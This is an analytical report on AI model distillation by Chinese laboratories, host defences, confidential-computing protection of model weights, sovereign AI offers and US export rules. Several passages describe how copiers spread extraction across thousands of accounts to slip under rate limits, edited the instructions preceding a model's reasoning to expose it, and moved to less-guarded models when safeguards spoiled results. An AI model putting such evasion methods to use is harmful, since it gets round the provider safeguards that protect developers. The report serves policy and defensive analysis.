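The agencies claim that distillation is the "core" of the six companies' development strategy rather than a supplement. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which show how much the companies wanted the data but not how much it helped them. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the published figures don't measure distillation's role in China's wider AI sector. A direct test would compare versions of the same model trained with and without the American answers. Only the companies could run this test on their own models, and they have strong reasons not to publish the results.

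The agencies also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. The figure does leave that out, but DeepSeek had already said in its technical report that it covers only the official training run, not earlier research and experiments. The agencies don't give a corrected figure.

There is much better evidence that Chinese laboratories train substantial models themselves. By outside estimates, their largest training runs used roughly 500 times as many operations as the imitation step calculated above. The laboratories also go to great trouble to get chips. The House Select Committee on the CCP cites reports that ByteDance was to use about 36,000 advanced NVIDIA chips in Malaysia, and that DeepSeek was developing its next model on several thousand chips that the United States bars from export to China. The committee concludes that China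 could not field a competitive AI industry without the combination of foreign equipment, chips and stolen abilities. Even if that is right, distillation is one contribution among several.

Distillation probably matters most late in training, when a developer trains a broad model to reason well and carry out long programming tasks. The campaigns concentrated on those abilities, and DeepSeek's experiment with R1 shows that the gains can be large. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours, which suggests that it found the answers valuable. Distillation may well have saved these laboratories months, but nobody has shown that it accounts for most of their progress.

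Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls, because copying at scale also requires advanced chips. The argument holds for building the student model and for practice-based training, which takes a lot of computing. It is weak for plain imitation, which a company could do on rented chips below the licence threshold. Anthropic has long supported chip controls, so it benefits from an argument that explains why Chinese models improved despite them.

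### Defences and their cost to honest customers

A rate limit on each account does very little to stop copying spread across thousands of accounts. The Alibaba campaign disclosed in June ran 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 accounts over 45 days, an average of about 26 per account per day, which a single programmer can easily exceed. Even at the later peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day from 3,500 accounts, each account averaged about one request every 100 seconds, which is ordinary for a company's automated software. A limit strict enough to hinder the copying would make the service useless to many paying customers.

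Hosts have more success when they look for accounts that behave alike. The agencies' warning signs, reported in Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), include use around the clock without human pauses, new subscriptions that immediately reach maximum usage, and sudden changes in identifying details. Anthropic has trained classifiers to recognise extraction attempts and tries to identify accounts run by the same organisation so that it can ban them together.

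Honest customers sometimes look suspicious too. A service might have a million accounts, 5,000 of which belong to copiers. A detector that caught 90 percent of the copiers and wrongly flagged 1 percent of everyone else would flag 4,500 copiers and 9,950 honest customers. Anthropic has not published its real error rates.

Anthropic can demand proof of identity from flagged customers and ban accounts that don't provide it. This is a nuisance for innocent customers, and some will dislike handing over their documents, but they can clear themselves. The agencies recommend that hosts go further and subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers, or move them to a weaker model without telling them. A hospital flagged by mistake would then get worse answers and have no way of knowing, so asking for proof of identity seems better.

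Withholding the model's reasoning affects every customer. A programmer who sees only a summary has a harder time finding where the model went wrong. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic also stopped new API accounts from changing the instructions and messages that precede Claude's reasoning, because copiers used such edits to expose that reasoning. Some developers will have had legitimate reasons to make the same edits.

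A host can also protect a model's most dangerous abilities with safeguards or by limiting who can use it. Anthropic reports that Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking ability, gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results, and turned to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, which it judged less well protected. Anthropic saw no attempts to copy Mythos 5, which is available by invitation only. Limiting access works, but it keeps the model from most of the people who would pay for it, and it helps less if competitors leave similar abilities unguarded.

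These measures do little to stop someone from copying a model using conversations that a customer had legitimately and somebody later sold, because the host sees only a customer asking normal questions and the copier never opens an account.

### How much control a host keeps

A developer that hosts a model has less control over the model's abilities than over its weights. Once another laboratory has trained a student model on the hosted model's answers, the developer can't remove the copied abilities, and if the laboratory publishes the student's weights, anyone can have them. Hosting is therefore less secure than it first appears for customers and governments that care mainly about abilities.

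The copier still gets much less than someone who has the weights. It needs a strong model of its own, it learns only from the answers it collects, and it has to come back for more whenever the developer releases something better. Each time, the host can see and refuse its requests. Anthropic's defences made some campaigns fail and forced others to keep replacing their accounts, although the copying continued and the volume Anthropic detected rose sharply between February and July.

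Someone who has the weights can distil the model far better than someone who only has hosted access. They can read all of its reasoning, record the exact probability of every token, and run it day and night on their own machines. The developer cannot ban them, and would probably learn of the distilled model only when somebody released it.

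## Running protected weights on hardware the developer does not own

Developers of closed models don't want customers to hold a readable copy of the weights. But some customers want the model in their own building, because their records aren't allowed to leave it or because a foreign government could cut off a remote service. Ordinary encryption protects the weights on the way there, but once the model is running, it doesn't protect them from whoever administers the server.

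Confidential computing is meant to close this gap. The chips set aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment or enclave, whose memory even the operating system cannot read. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular), describes how to run a model inside one. It also mentions calculating directly on encrypted numbers, but that technique is not yet practical for large models.

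### From the encrypted file to the first answer

Suppose an American developer sends a model to a bank's data centre in Mumbai. The developer encrypts the weights and puts the key in a key server. It prepares the program that will load and run the model, and computes a checksum of that program, called a measurement, which is designed so that nobody can practically write a different program with the same checksum. It also writes a release policy listing the program, firmware and chips that may receive the key. The bank can keep the encrypted file on ordinary disks.

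When the bank starts the machine, the hardware measures the software as it loads, then signs a report of the results, called an attestation. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the factory fuses a private signing key into each Blackwell GPU, where no software can read it. The main processor supplies its own report, because part of the program runs there.

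A verifier then compares the evidence with the developer's list. In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the verifier first sends a fresh random number that the machine must include in its evidence, so the bank cannot replay a good report from last week. The verifier rejects evidence that shows unexpected firmware, an unexpected program, disabled security features or revoked certificates.

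The key server releases the key only after this check. Its reply travels over the bank's network, where the bank can record it. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the protected program therefore creates a temporary pair of keys and includes the public one in the signed report. The key server encrypts its reply with that public key, and only the protected program has the private key that decrypts it.

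The program can now decrypt the weights inside protected memory and start answering questions. NVIDIA's Blackwell servers also encrypt traffic between the processor and the GPUs, and between GPUs. If the bank changes the program so that it writes the weights to disk, the measurement changes and the key server does not send the key.

### What the developer has to trust

| Step | What the developer relies on | What a failure could allow |
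|---|---|---|
| Encrypting the weights | The encryption, and its own care with the original | Theft of a readable copy before delivery |
| Measuring and signing | The chip makers' designs, factories and firmware | A false report from an unprotected machine |
| Checking the report | The verifier and its list of approved versions | Approval of an altered or faulty program |
| Releasing the key | The key server and its administrators | Decryption of the file on any computer |
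| Running the model | The approved program, the chips' isolation and the site's physical security | Theft of the weights from a working machine |

Outsiders can check only part of the chip makers' work. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) found that the only open-source component of NVIDIA's system was the kernel module, the software that connects the GPU to the operating system. The paper tested what it could and had to speculate about some of the rest.

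The approved program needs just as much care, because it handles the decrypted weights and a bug might leak them. If the developer finds a serious flaw in an old version, it must remove that version from the approved list. Otherwise an attacker could run the old version, receive the key in the normal way and then exploit the flaw.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic discuss three places for the key server. A cloud company's key service is the most convenient, but the cloud company, or an intruder who takes over the developer's account, could change the policy and decrypt the weights. The developer can instead run the key server on its own machine, which requires a secure connection and some difficult engineering. It can also run the key server inside the enclave, so the key never leaves protected memory. RAND's two highest security levels effectively require this last option.

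In NVIDIA's design for customers' premises, the key server is on site, and the developer uploads the keys and the policy for releasing them. NVIDIA promises that the developer keeps "exclusive control of model weights and source code". But Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a key server controlled by anyone other than the developer breaks the guarantee if only software rules protect it. NVIDIA's promise therefore depends on who administers the key server and whether its hardware can keep the customer out.

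### Hiding the customer's data and hiding the weights

The same hardware can hide a customer's questions and answers from the developer and the weights from the customer. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat these as independent aims. An installation can serve either or both, so a seller who advertises "confidential AI" may mean only one of them.

The Canadian developer Cohere mainly offers to hide customers' data. According to its *Security Model*, the Model Vault Encrypted service is designed so that neither Cohere nor the company supplying the computers can read prompts or responses. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists installations that protect both model weights and customers' data, including one from Dell and SpaceXAI that runs on customers' premises.

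A developer that hides its weights from the customer can still read the customer's traffic if both agree. If the installation also hides the traffic from the developer, the developer cannot see how the customer uses the model. The developer can still build filters into the approved program, and the customer cannot remove them without changing the program's measurement. But if someone finds a way around the filters, the developer may never find out.

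If the developer builds the program, the customer can't be sure that it doesn't send data back to the developer. The developer has the same worry about the weights if the data centre builds it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's best solution is a reproducible build, in which both sides read the source code, compile it separately and check that they get identical programs. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* similarly calls for mutual attestation.

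Under NVIDIA's less demanding *Trust & Threat Model*, the parties agree on signed software and permitted network connections, and review the source code only where the stakes justify it. NVIDIA accepts that its system cannot protect a customer from a malicious program supplied by the developer. A customer can protect itself more simply by disconnecting the machine from outside networks, which leaves the program no obvious way to send data back to the developer.

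### What the data-centre owner can still do

The owner can switch the machine off, cut its network connection or refuse to start the program, as NVIDIA acknowledges. A host government can order the owner to do any of these. Confidential computing protects the developer's secrets but gives the developer no way to keep the service running.

The hardware's owner also keeps the encrypted file, and can store it in the hope that the key leaks or someone breaks the encryption. This risk is serious for diplomatic messages, which may stay sensitive for decades, but less so for a frontier model, which free models may match within a year.

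Starting the model on a second machine might be easier. If the release policy accepts any genuine chip running the approved program, the owner could perhaps buy another server and obtain the key for it. A careful developer would list each permitted machine in the policy.

A customer with its own machine can also distil the model from the model's answers, and the developer cannot close the customer's account. Collecting 800,000 worked solutions of 5,000 tokens each would take about nine days at 5,000 tokens a second, the illustrative speed of a two-server installation. DeepSeek used about that many examples for its smaller models. The developer could write the program to hide the model's reasoning or limit the customer's speed, but would not see the copying in progress.

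### People with physical access

NVIDIA has described theft by the infrastructure owner as the biggest risk for companies that deploy proprietary models. The owner also has the best physical access to the machine, and the technology protecting the weights is weakest against someone with physical access.

In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack on current Intel and AMD processors. According to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*, someone with physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment could extract secret keys from the protected areas, including keys for signing attestations. NVIDIA's GPU protection relies on the processor's attestation, so an attacker could also run AI software unprotected while making it appear protected.

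A false attestation is about the worst kind of failure for a developer. If the key server accepts it, the server sends the key to an unprotected machine whose owner already has the encrypted file. The owner can then decrypt the weights without having to read a terabyte of data out of protected memory.

The manufacturers consider such attacks outside the protection they promise. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that physical attacks are out of scope and that AMD plans no fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) also places them out of scope. NVIDIA says its design for customers' premises does not cover physical attacks either. However, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* offers firmware updates for a different physical attack as an extra precaution.

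Their position is understandable for a product designed for cloud companies. A cloud customer mostly fears a hacker or a dishonest administrator working remotely, and the cloud company's guards can keep strangers away from the servers. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a research survey, describes how designers gave up resistance to physical attack to keep the protection fast. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), a robust fix would require changes to the encryption hardware inside the processor, so waiting for one was not realistic as of 2026.

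Some weaknesses can be exploited without physical access. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* describes a flaw in some recent processors that an administrator could exploit through software. Firmware updates can fix such flaws, and a developer can refuse to release the key to a machine that lacks the updates.

A developer can reduce the physical risk by choosing where its weights go. Intel advises anyone relying on its protection to understand how well the machines are physically guarded, and says that during attestation, owners can identify the machines they control. A developer could then release keys only to machines in a trusted company's data centre and reject even a genuine chip if it is in an unknown building.

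Guards employed by the customer do not protect the weights from theft by the customer itself. RAND's two highest security levels call for confidential computing that resists physical attack, but manufacturers say they do not guarantee this for today's processors. The developer could add a sealed room, cameras and its own staff, but the installation would then closely resemble a site the developer operates itself.

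How much this matters depends on the customer. A hospital probably has neither the skill nor the motive to attack its own server, and confidential computing gives the developer decent protection against the hospital's administrators and anyone who hacks their accounts. A foreign intelligence service with a server in its own laboratory has plenty of time to attack it and can accept ruining a few servers in the process. If such a service controls the building, a developer should assume that delivering the encrypted weights may amount to handing them over.

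### The cost in speed

Confidential computing slows inference only a little on a well-configured server. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same models with and without protection on one server with eight B200 chips. Inference was about 1 to 3 percent slower with good settings and 30 to 40 percent slower with some unmodified software. Training was 10 to 13 percent slower.

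The GPUs calculate as fast as before, but encryption slows communication. Asad and Grunseid found that submitting each piece of work from the processor to a GPU took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45. In a simulated model that needed about 181 submissions per step, protection made each step take 2.4 times as long. Bundling the submissions reduced the increase to 4 percent.

NVIDIA tested its newer B300 chips and measured slowdowns of 1.0 to 7.5 percent, depending on the workload. NVIDIA sells the chips, and Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, so both groups have an interest in the results. But both published their settings, and NVIDIA reported slightly larger slowdowns than Asad and Grunseid did. On this evidence, speed is no longer a good reason to leave the protection off.

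Model size can still be a constraint, because the protection on Blackwell servers covers at most eight linked GPUs. Eight B200s have about 1,460 gigabytes of usable memory, enough for a model as large as Mistral Large 4 with its weights rounded to one byte each. The cheaper kind of machine in NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* has a little over 800 gigabytes and could hold such a model only if its weights were rounded more heavily.

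### Gemini in a disconnected building

Google offers its Gemini models on Google Distributed Cloud, a system it manages on customers' premises. The system ranges in size from one server to hundreds of racks and can be connected to a network or air-gapped, meaning cut off from outside networks. In April 2026, NVIDIA announced that Gemini was available in preview on the system, running on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. The cloud company Cirrascale also offers Gemini on a disconnected appliance, a Google-certified Dell machine with eight NVIDIA GPUs, according to *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026).

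The weights of a closed frontier model are therefore in customers' buildings, or soon will be. NVIDIA emphasises that prompts and customers' fine-tuning data stay encrypted. Enterprise AI World's *NVIDIA and Google Cloud Bring Agentic AI Reasoning to Enterprises* adds that model owners can protect their models against unauthorised access and tampering. So the customer has physical custody of the machine but is not supposed to get a readable copy of the weights. These announcements do not say who administers the key server.

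According to the headline of the article on Cirrascale's appliance, Gemini will "vanish when you pull the plug". Memory loses its contents without power, so any decrypted weights in it would disappear. An encrypted file on disk would survive, but the machine would need the key again to restart the model.

Attestation can work without an outside connection if the verifier and the key server are both on site. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes a local service, Trust Outpost, which stores copies of the approved measurements and of the data on revoked certificates. These copies can go out of date. If NVIDIA revokes a compromised chip's certificate on Monday and the next delivery of data is on Friday, the local verifier may accept that chip until then.

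To update a disconnected model, somebody has to bring in the new encrypted weights, the new program and its measurements, then add the new key and take the old program off the approved list. A customer that distrusts the new version or prefers the old one can refuse the delivery.

Key expiry lets the developer keep some control without visiting the site. The key server can stop releasing the key after a certain date, but NVIDIA's attestation normally happens only at start-up, so a machine that is already running would keep running. The program therefore also has to shut itself down and erase the weights from memory when the licence ends.

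This requires the program to have the correct date. An offline machine cannot get the date from an outside server, and if it relies on the owner's clock, the owner can set the clock back. The program could count its own running time instead, but it would have to keep the count through a restart. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that a lack of permanent storage makes it hard to run a key server inside some current enclaves, and the same lack would make it hard to save the count. A separate tamper-resistant device with its own clock could solve the problem, if the owner cannot defeat that device too.

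A developer can easily withdraw a model over a network, because the program can request permission every hour and stop if it gets none. Without a network, the developer can only withhold new keys and wait for the current one to expire. A 30-day key limits that wait to a month, but a hospital could lose its model because the courier bringing the next key was late. A one-year key protects the hospital from such interruptions and from a sudden cutoff ordered by Washington, but by the time it expires, free models may have caught up with the one the developer wants to withdraw.

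## Sovereign inference and what a foreign customer can buy

A hospital with a locked model and a one-year key can keep using the model for up to a year after its supplier, or its supplier's government, decides to cut it off. Sellers use the word "sovereign" for many arrangements that offer much less protection. UAE Preferred, a promotional site, describes a data centre in Abu Dhabi as delivering "secure, sovereign and scalable compute to US companies", without making clear whose sovereignty is meant.

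### Six questions for the seller

A customer can find out what a sovereign offer contains by asking:

1. Where do the data sit?
2. Who operates the machines?
3. Whose law binds the operator?
4. Who holds the encryption keys?
5. Who can stop the service?
6. Who holds the weights?

The first is the easiest to satisfy, because the seller only has to put servers in the right country. That may be enough to comply with a privacy law, but it is weak evidence of who has control. The second takes more effort, since the seller has to hire local staff or find a local partner.

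Local staff may still work for a foreign parent company. The CLOUD Act, an American law passed in 2018, requires American providers to hand over data they control in response to a valid legal demand, wherever the data are stored. In June 2025, Microsoft's legal director in France told a French Senate inquiry that he could not guarantee that the company would never pass French citizens' data to American authorities without French approval.

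A customer may hold the encryption keys to its own files, so that the operator can't read them in storage. The keys to the model's weights are separate, and developers of closed models normally keep them.

A ministry could have kept its data in the country, used local operators and held its own data keys, and still have lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026, along with everybody else. The order told Anthropic to stop serving foreign nationals, wherever the servers were. Only a customer with a copy it could run itself could have kept using the model. The last two questions therefore matter most to anyone worried about a cutoff, and most offers leave both with the developer.

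### OpenAI's country programme

In May 2025 OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, a programme that it says helps governments build "sovereign AI capability in coordination with the U.S. government". It hoped for ten partnerships in the first phase. The first was a data-centre project in Abu Dhabi, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*. The site is to draw one gigawatt of power, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) says it is part of a planned five-gigawatt cluster.

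The Decoder reports that the Emirati company G42 is paying for the site in the Emirates and that two American companies, OpenAI and Oracle, will operate it. OpenAI promised to make ChatGPT available nationwide and to help the government use its tools in fields such as health care and energy, but it did not promise the Emirates a copy of any model.

OpenAI would still need weights in Abu Dhabi to run a model there. The Decoder notes that Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser, controls G42. RAND's warning about host governments therefore applies directly, even if the United States and the UAE have excellent relations. Physical custody of the building might one day let the UAE take the weights, but it doesn't give the country any right to use them.

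OpenAI's German project goes further on the second and third questions. In September 2025, OpenAI and the software company SAP announced a service for the German public sector, on a cloud that SAP's subsidiary Delos runs with Microsoft's software. An American order could bind OpenAI more easily than Delos. Such an order could end the supply of new model versions, and might also stop the current one if OpenAI has kept any technical control over it. A German ministry should ask about both risks before signing.

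### European clouds and Mistral

Microsoft, Amazon and Google have all built European services that answer the first four questions fairly well. Microsoft announced in 2025 that only staff living in Europe would control remote access to the systems behind its European sovereign cloud, and that customers could keep their keys on their own hardware. Amazon opened a separate European cloud in January 2026, starting in Brandenburg, Germany. German subsidiaries run it with staff who live in the EU, and Amazon says the cloud can keep running if it loses its connection to the rest of the company.

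The Brandenburg staff might therefore be physically able to keep a model running after an American order to stop, but their parent company is in Seattle and would face American penalties if they did.

Google and Microsoft also license their cloud software to European operators. In France, the defence company Thales controls S3NS, which uses Google's software, and Orange and Capgemini own a company that uses Microsoft's. These operators have no American parent, but they depend on American suppliers for updates, so a cutoff would probably leave them with a working cloud that slowly became outdated and insecure.

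Microsoft has tried to reassure customers about the fifth question. In April 2025 it promised to contest in court any government order to suspend its European cloud operations, and to write that promise into its contracts with European governments. It also said it would store a backup of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if necessary. The promise to sue has some value against a slow or doubtful order, but it would have done little on 12 June, when Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. The backup would help a partner maintain the cloud software, but a partner that wanted to keep serving a closed model would also need the model's weights.

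Mistral answers all six questions in the customer's favour if the customer is willing to run the model itself. Anyone can download the weights of Mistral's open models and run them without the company's involvement. In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral for models on infrastructure under French control. A customer that runs the model itself pays Mistral for expertise and support, and could keep using the model if the company failed or changed hands.

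The drawback is that Mistral's models are less capable than frontier models. In the summer of 2026, The National Law Review called Mistral the only laboratory outside the United States and China consistently described as near the frontier, but judged its flagship to be a strong open model rather than a frontier one.

| Offer | Data | Operator | Law over the operator | Keys | Who can stop the model | Who holds the weights |
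|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI in Abu Dhabi | Not specified in the announcement | OpenAI and Oracle | American and Emirati | Not specified in the announcement | OpenAI, Oracle and both governments | OpenAI or its agent |
| Microsoft's or Amazon's own European cloud | EU | European staff of the American company | European, and American through the parent | Customer can hold the data keys | Cloud company, or Washington through it | Cloud company or developer |
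| European operator with American software | France or Germany | European company | European | Customer or operator can hold the data keys | Operator; perhaps the model's developer | Depends on the model |
| Gemini on a disconnected machine | Customer's site | Google, a partner or the customer | Depends on the operator | Customer for its data; model keys depend on the contract | Customer at once; whoever controls the model keys when they expire | Customer has an encrypted copy |
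| Open Mistral model on the customer's machines | Customer's site | Customer | Customer's own | Customer | Customer | Customer |

### The July 2026 rule on chips for the Emirates

On 10 July 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) let approved organisations in the UAE receive advanced AI chips without a licence (*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, Federal Register, 2026). Everyone else in the country still needs one. The exemption applies only if the final recipient and every end user are on the approved list.

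The list has three parts. The first is Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces but not state-owned corporations or government contractors. The second is G42 and its subsidiary Core42, which are on the list until 6 April 2027. The third is Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI, and their subsidiaries. Anthropic isn't named, though it could presumably serve Emirati customers from Amazon's or Google's machines.

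If G42 and Core42 have not become American companies by that April date, they will have to apply to keep their approval. The rule therefore encourages the UAE's leading AI company to put itself under American law, which is close to the opposite of what a buyer usually means by sovereignty. It also suggests that BIS cares more about which country's law binds the operator than about where the machines are.

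A private hospital in Dubai that wants its own frontier-class server has to ask BIS for approval. The Commerce Secretary then has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The hospital might find it much easier to rent capacity from Microsoft. A ministry can buy the server without a licence, but hiring a local contractor to run it is risky, because the contractor could count as an end user and the ministry's approval doesn't cover the contractor.

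Approved operators must still follow BIS's controls on particular uses and users. Under one of these, the November 2026 rule on rented chips, an approved operator in Abu Dhabi needs a licence to supply a Chinese company with more computing power than the rule allows.

The July rule covers who may have chips and other equipment, and doesn't mention model weights. It requires none of the guards, capped interfaces or staff checks that the AI Diffusion Rule would have required for weights stored abroad. BIS may have obtained some protections privately, through conditions on individual deals, but the public rule leaves the developer to decide whether an Emirati customer may have the model.

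Qatar, like the Emirates, gets special terms. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) reports a November agreement to allow exports of American chips worth tens of billions of dollars. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's new name for AI.

### The American exports programme

The US government prefers to promote a complete American package to most other countries. An executive order set up the American AI Exports Program to sell such packages and reduce other countries' reliance on technology from America's adversaries. China is the main rival. Huawei and other Chinese companies have expanded aggressively in Europe and Latin America, according to the Hindustan Times article *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft*.

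The International Trade Administration asked groups of companies to cover five layers in its *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026): hardware and cloud services, data systems, models, security, and applications. Companies submitted 78 applications, according to the agency's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). In November the Commerce Department selected 33 groups. Nineteen companies, including Microsoft and IBM, lead these groups, and some lead more than one, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs*.

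American diplomats will now offer foreign buyers a choice of these packages. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes one in which Salesforce offers its own and other companies' models through its cloud, which runs on American infrastructure. A second route opened on 30 November for companies that want support for a single deal and don't need to supply all five layers.

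Applicants had to describe who would build, own, operate and support the package. The programme doesn't require the operator to be American, so a consortium could let a local company run the machines. But Americans must own and control at least 51 percent of the company that owns a closed model, and no company from a "country of concern", such as China, may own any model in the package.

Two exceptions could help a customer that wants more control. In exceptional cases, a foreign company can supply the model for a package sold in its own country. A consortium can also use a foreign open model if an American-owned company deploys, fine-tunes, secures and supports it. IBM could in principle offer Mistral's open weights to a ministry in Brazil. If the contract put the weights on the ministry's own machines, the ministry could keep using them after IBM left.

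These exceptions make the programme more flexible than its name implies. But the benefits of selection all go to the seller, which gets diplomatic introductions, faster licence reviews and help with federal financing. Buyers get no promise that Washington will let the service continue. A ministry that bought a package in December would have no more formal protection from another order like June's than one that bought ordinary access with a credit card.

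Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) criticise the programme from the American side in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*. They want the government to use it as economic statecraft, and warn against officially approving deals that companies would have made anyway. By that test, a package for a wealthy customer that already buys from Microsoft achieves little, while one for a government choosing between Huawei and an American supplier might achieve a great deal.

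### Reactions to the June order

The order came at an awkward time for America's allies, three days before the leaders of the G7, the group of seven large democracies, began a summit in Evian with AI already on the agenda. The European Commission was also about to join Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure supplies of chips and critical minerals, according to *AI takes centre stage at G7* (Bertuzzi, 2026). Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier accepted that powerful models might need restrictions but objected to treating Europe like everybody else, saying, "I would challenge you to find a more trusted partner than Europe."

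President Macron called it a "good thing" that American officials recognised the danger of frontier models, but described their response as "strictly nationalist", according to SecurityWeek's *French President Urges US to Share Cutting-Edge AI*. He asked the Americans to share their best models with other democracies and proposed that their security agencies work more closely together. He also said France would spend more on its own AI industry in case cooperation failed.

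The European Union had published plans to support its own technology companies earlier that month, before the order. Bertuzzi reports that member states still disagree about how far to go and how much to spend. The order gave supporters of the plans a good example to cite but did not reduce the cost.

Silicon Canals reports that Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, joined Macron in asking what happens to an economy when a foreign government can switch off its models. An opinion article in Mint described the order as part of a longer shift in American controls from chips to the use of AI itself. India has more reason than France to worry about not being treated as a trusted partner. The 2025 weights rule, for example, favoured French companies over Indian ones.

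The Japanese company Sakana AI soon advertised its Fugu Ultra model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", according to Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*. They also cite the Chinese developer Z.ai, which released GLM-5.2 the day after the order, and the city government of Rio de Janeiro, which published its own model a day later. Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, recommended open weights to customers who wanted to stay independent.

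Graylin and Rosenwasser say that none of this was a coincidence, and they are probably right about some of the advertising. But a model like GLM-5.2 takes more than a day to train, so the order cannot explain why these models existed.

There is much less evidence that customers have changed suppliers. Graylin and Rosenwasser point to OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models. Chinese open models handled less than 2 percent of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61 percent of the usage of its top models by mid-2026. However, the article appeared on 1 July, less than three weeks after the order, so most of the rise must have had other causes, such as low prices. OpenRouter is also designed for easy switching. A government with a three-year contract and thousands of trained staff can't switch as quickly, and six months is a short time to look for a change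 in what governments buy.

The law firm HSF Kramer advises companies to check their suppliers' contracts and plan for the sudden loss of an important model. It also notes that Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect customers' citizenship and nationality. That could make a future cutoff less disruptive for Americans, because Anthropic would no longer have to switch a model off for everyone. It could also make a cutoff more tempting to the government, which had to accept the loss of service at home in June, because next time only foreigners might lose access.

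### A ministry with sensitive files

Suppose Brazil's finance ministry wants a model to summarise tax investigations and help draft legal opinions. It has 2,000 staff who would use it, and some of the files could embarrass companies or governments if they leaked. The ministry can choose among:

- a closed American model in an American data centre
- the same model in an American company's data centre in São Paulo
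- a closed model with locked weights on the ministry's own machines
- an open model on the ministry's own machines

The hosted model is the easiest to start using and the most capable, since the ministry gets new versions on the day the developer releases them. But the ministry's files go to the United States, where American courts can reach them. If the US government issued another order like the one in June, the ministry would lose access to the model the same day.

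The data centre in São Paulo solves the ministry's data-location problem and gives Brazilian courts direct authority over the building. It does not protect the ministry from a cutoff, because the operator is still American. It also offers little protection from the CLOUD Act, although the ministry can reduce that risk by keeping its own encryption keys and having the operator process its files inside confidential-computing hardware.

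The third and fourth options require the ministry to buy chips, and Brazil is one of the five countries whose buyers have needed a licence for them since November 2026. The rule exempts buyers with American headquarters if the supplier reports the transaction, according to Morrison Foerster. Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in São Paulo without a licence, while the Brazilian ministry needs one to equip its own building. BIS was reasonably worried about chips being diverted to China, but the rule steers a cautious customer towards an American operator. A French or Japanese ministry would not face this obstacle.

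Once the machines are running, a model with locked weights would keep working through a cutoff until its key expired. The ministry needs to check whether the contract lets the machines restart without permission from an American server. If it doesn't, a power failure in the first week of a cutoff would stop the model just as an expired key would. The ministry's copy will also be weeks or months behind the hosted version, depending on how often the developer delivers updates.

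An open model has no such key, and an order to its developer would not affect a copy the ministry already had. But the best open models lag the closed frontier by roughly four to ten months, depending on the test. This gap would matter a lot to a team looking for software flaws, but probably much less to someone summarising a tax file. The ministry would also have to test the model, filter its answers and fix its faults, or pay a company to do so. If it chose a Chinese model, it might need to explain that choice to its allies, and later versions could be subject to Beijing's export controls.

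A rough calculation shows how much this independence costs. If each of the 2,000 staff uses 100,000 tokens a day, counting everything the model reads and writes, on 250 working days a year, the ministry uses:

2,000 × 100,000 × 250 = 5 × 10¹⁰ tokens

AISI paid about $85 for 100 million tokens with Claude Opus 4.6 in its hacking tests. At that rate, the ministry would pay $42,500 a year. The real bill could easily be five times as high, because providers discount text the model has just processed, and hacking tests reuse the same text far more often than an official's work on different files does. The range is therefore about $40,000 to $210,000 a year.

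For its own installation, the ministry needs two servers, which can serve about 100 people at once, or 5 percent of its staff. If each server costs $400,000 and lasts four years, the two cost $200,000 a year. Five engineers at $100,000 each add $500,000, and electricity for two machines drawing ten kilowatts each adds about $26,000 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. The total is roughly $730,000 a year, before any licence fee for a closed model. These prices are illustrative, but salaries would make up most of the total under most assumptions. A government could reduce the difference considerably by sharing one team of engineers among ten ministries.

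| | Ability | Cost per year | Legal exposure | Effect of an order like that of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted in the United States | Newest closed model | About $40,000 to $210,000 | American law over operator and data | Service stops at once |
| Hosted by an American company in São Paulo | Same, perhaps with a delay | Probably somewhat more | American and Brazilian law | Service stops at once |
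| Locked weights on the ministry's machines | Closed model, ageing between deliveries | About $730,000 plus a licence fee | Licence for chips; American law over updates and keys | Runs until the key expires |
| Open model on the ministry's machines | Several months behind | About $730,000 | Licence for chips; the model's own licence terms | None on a copy already installed |

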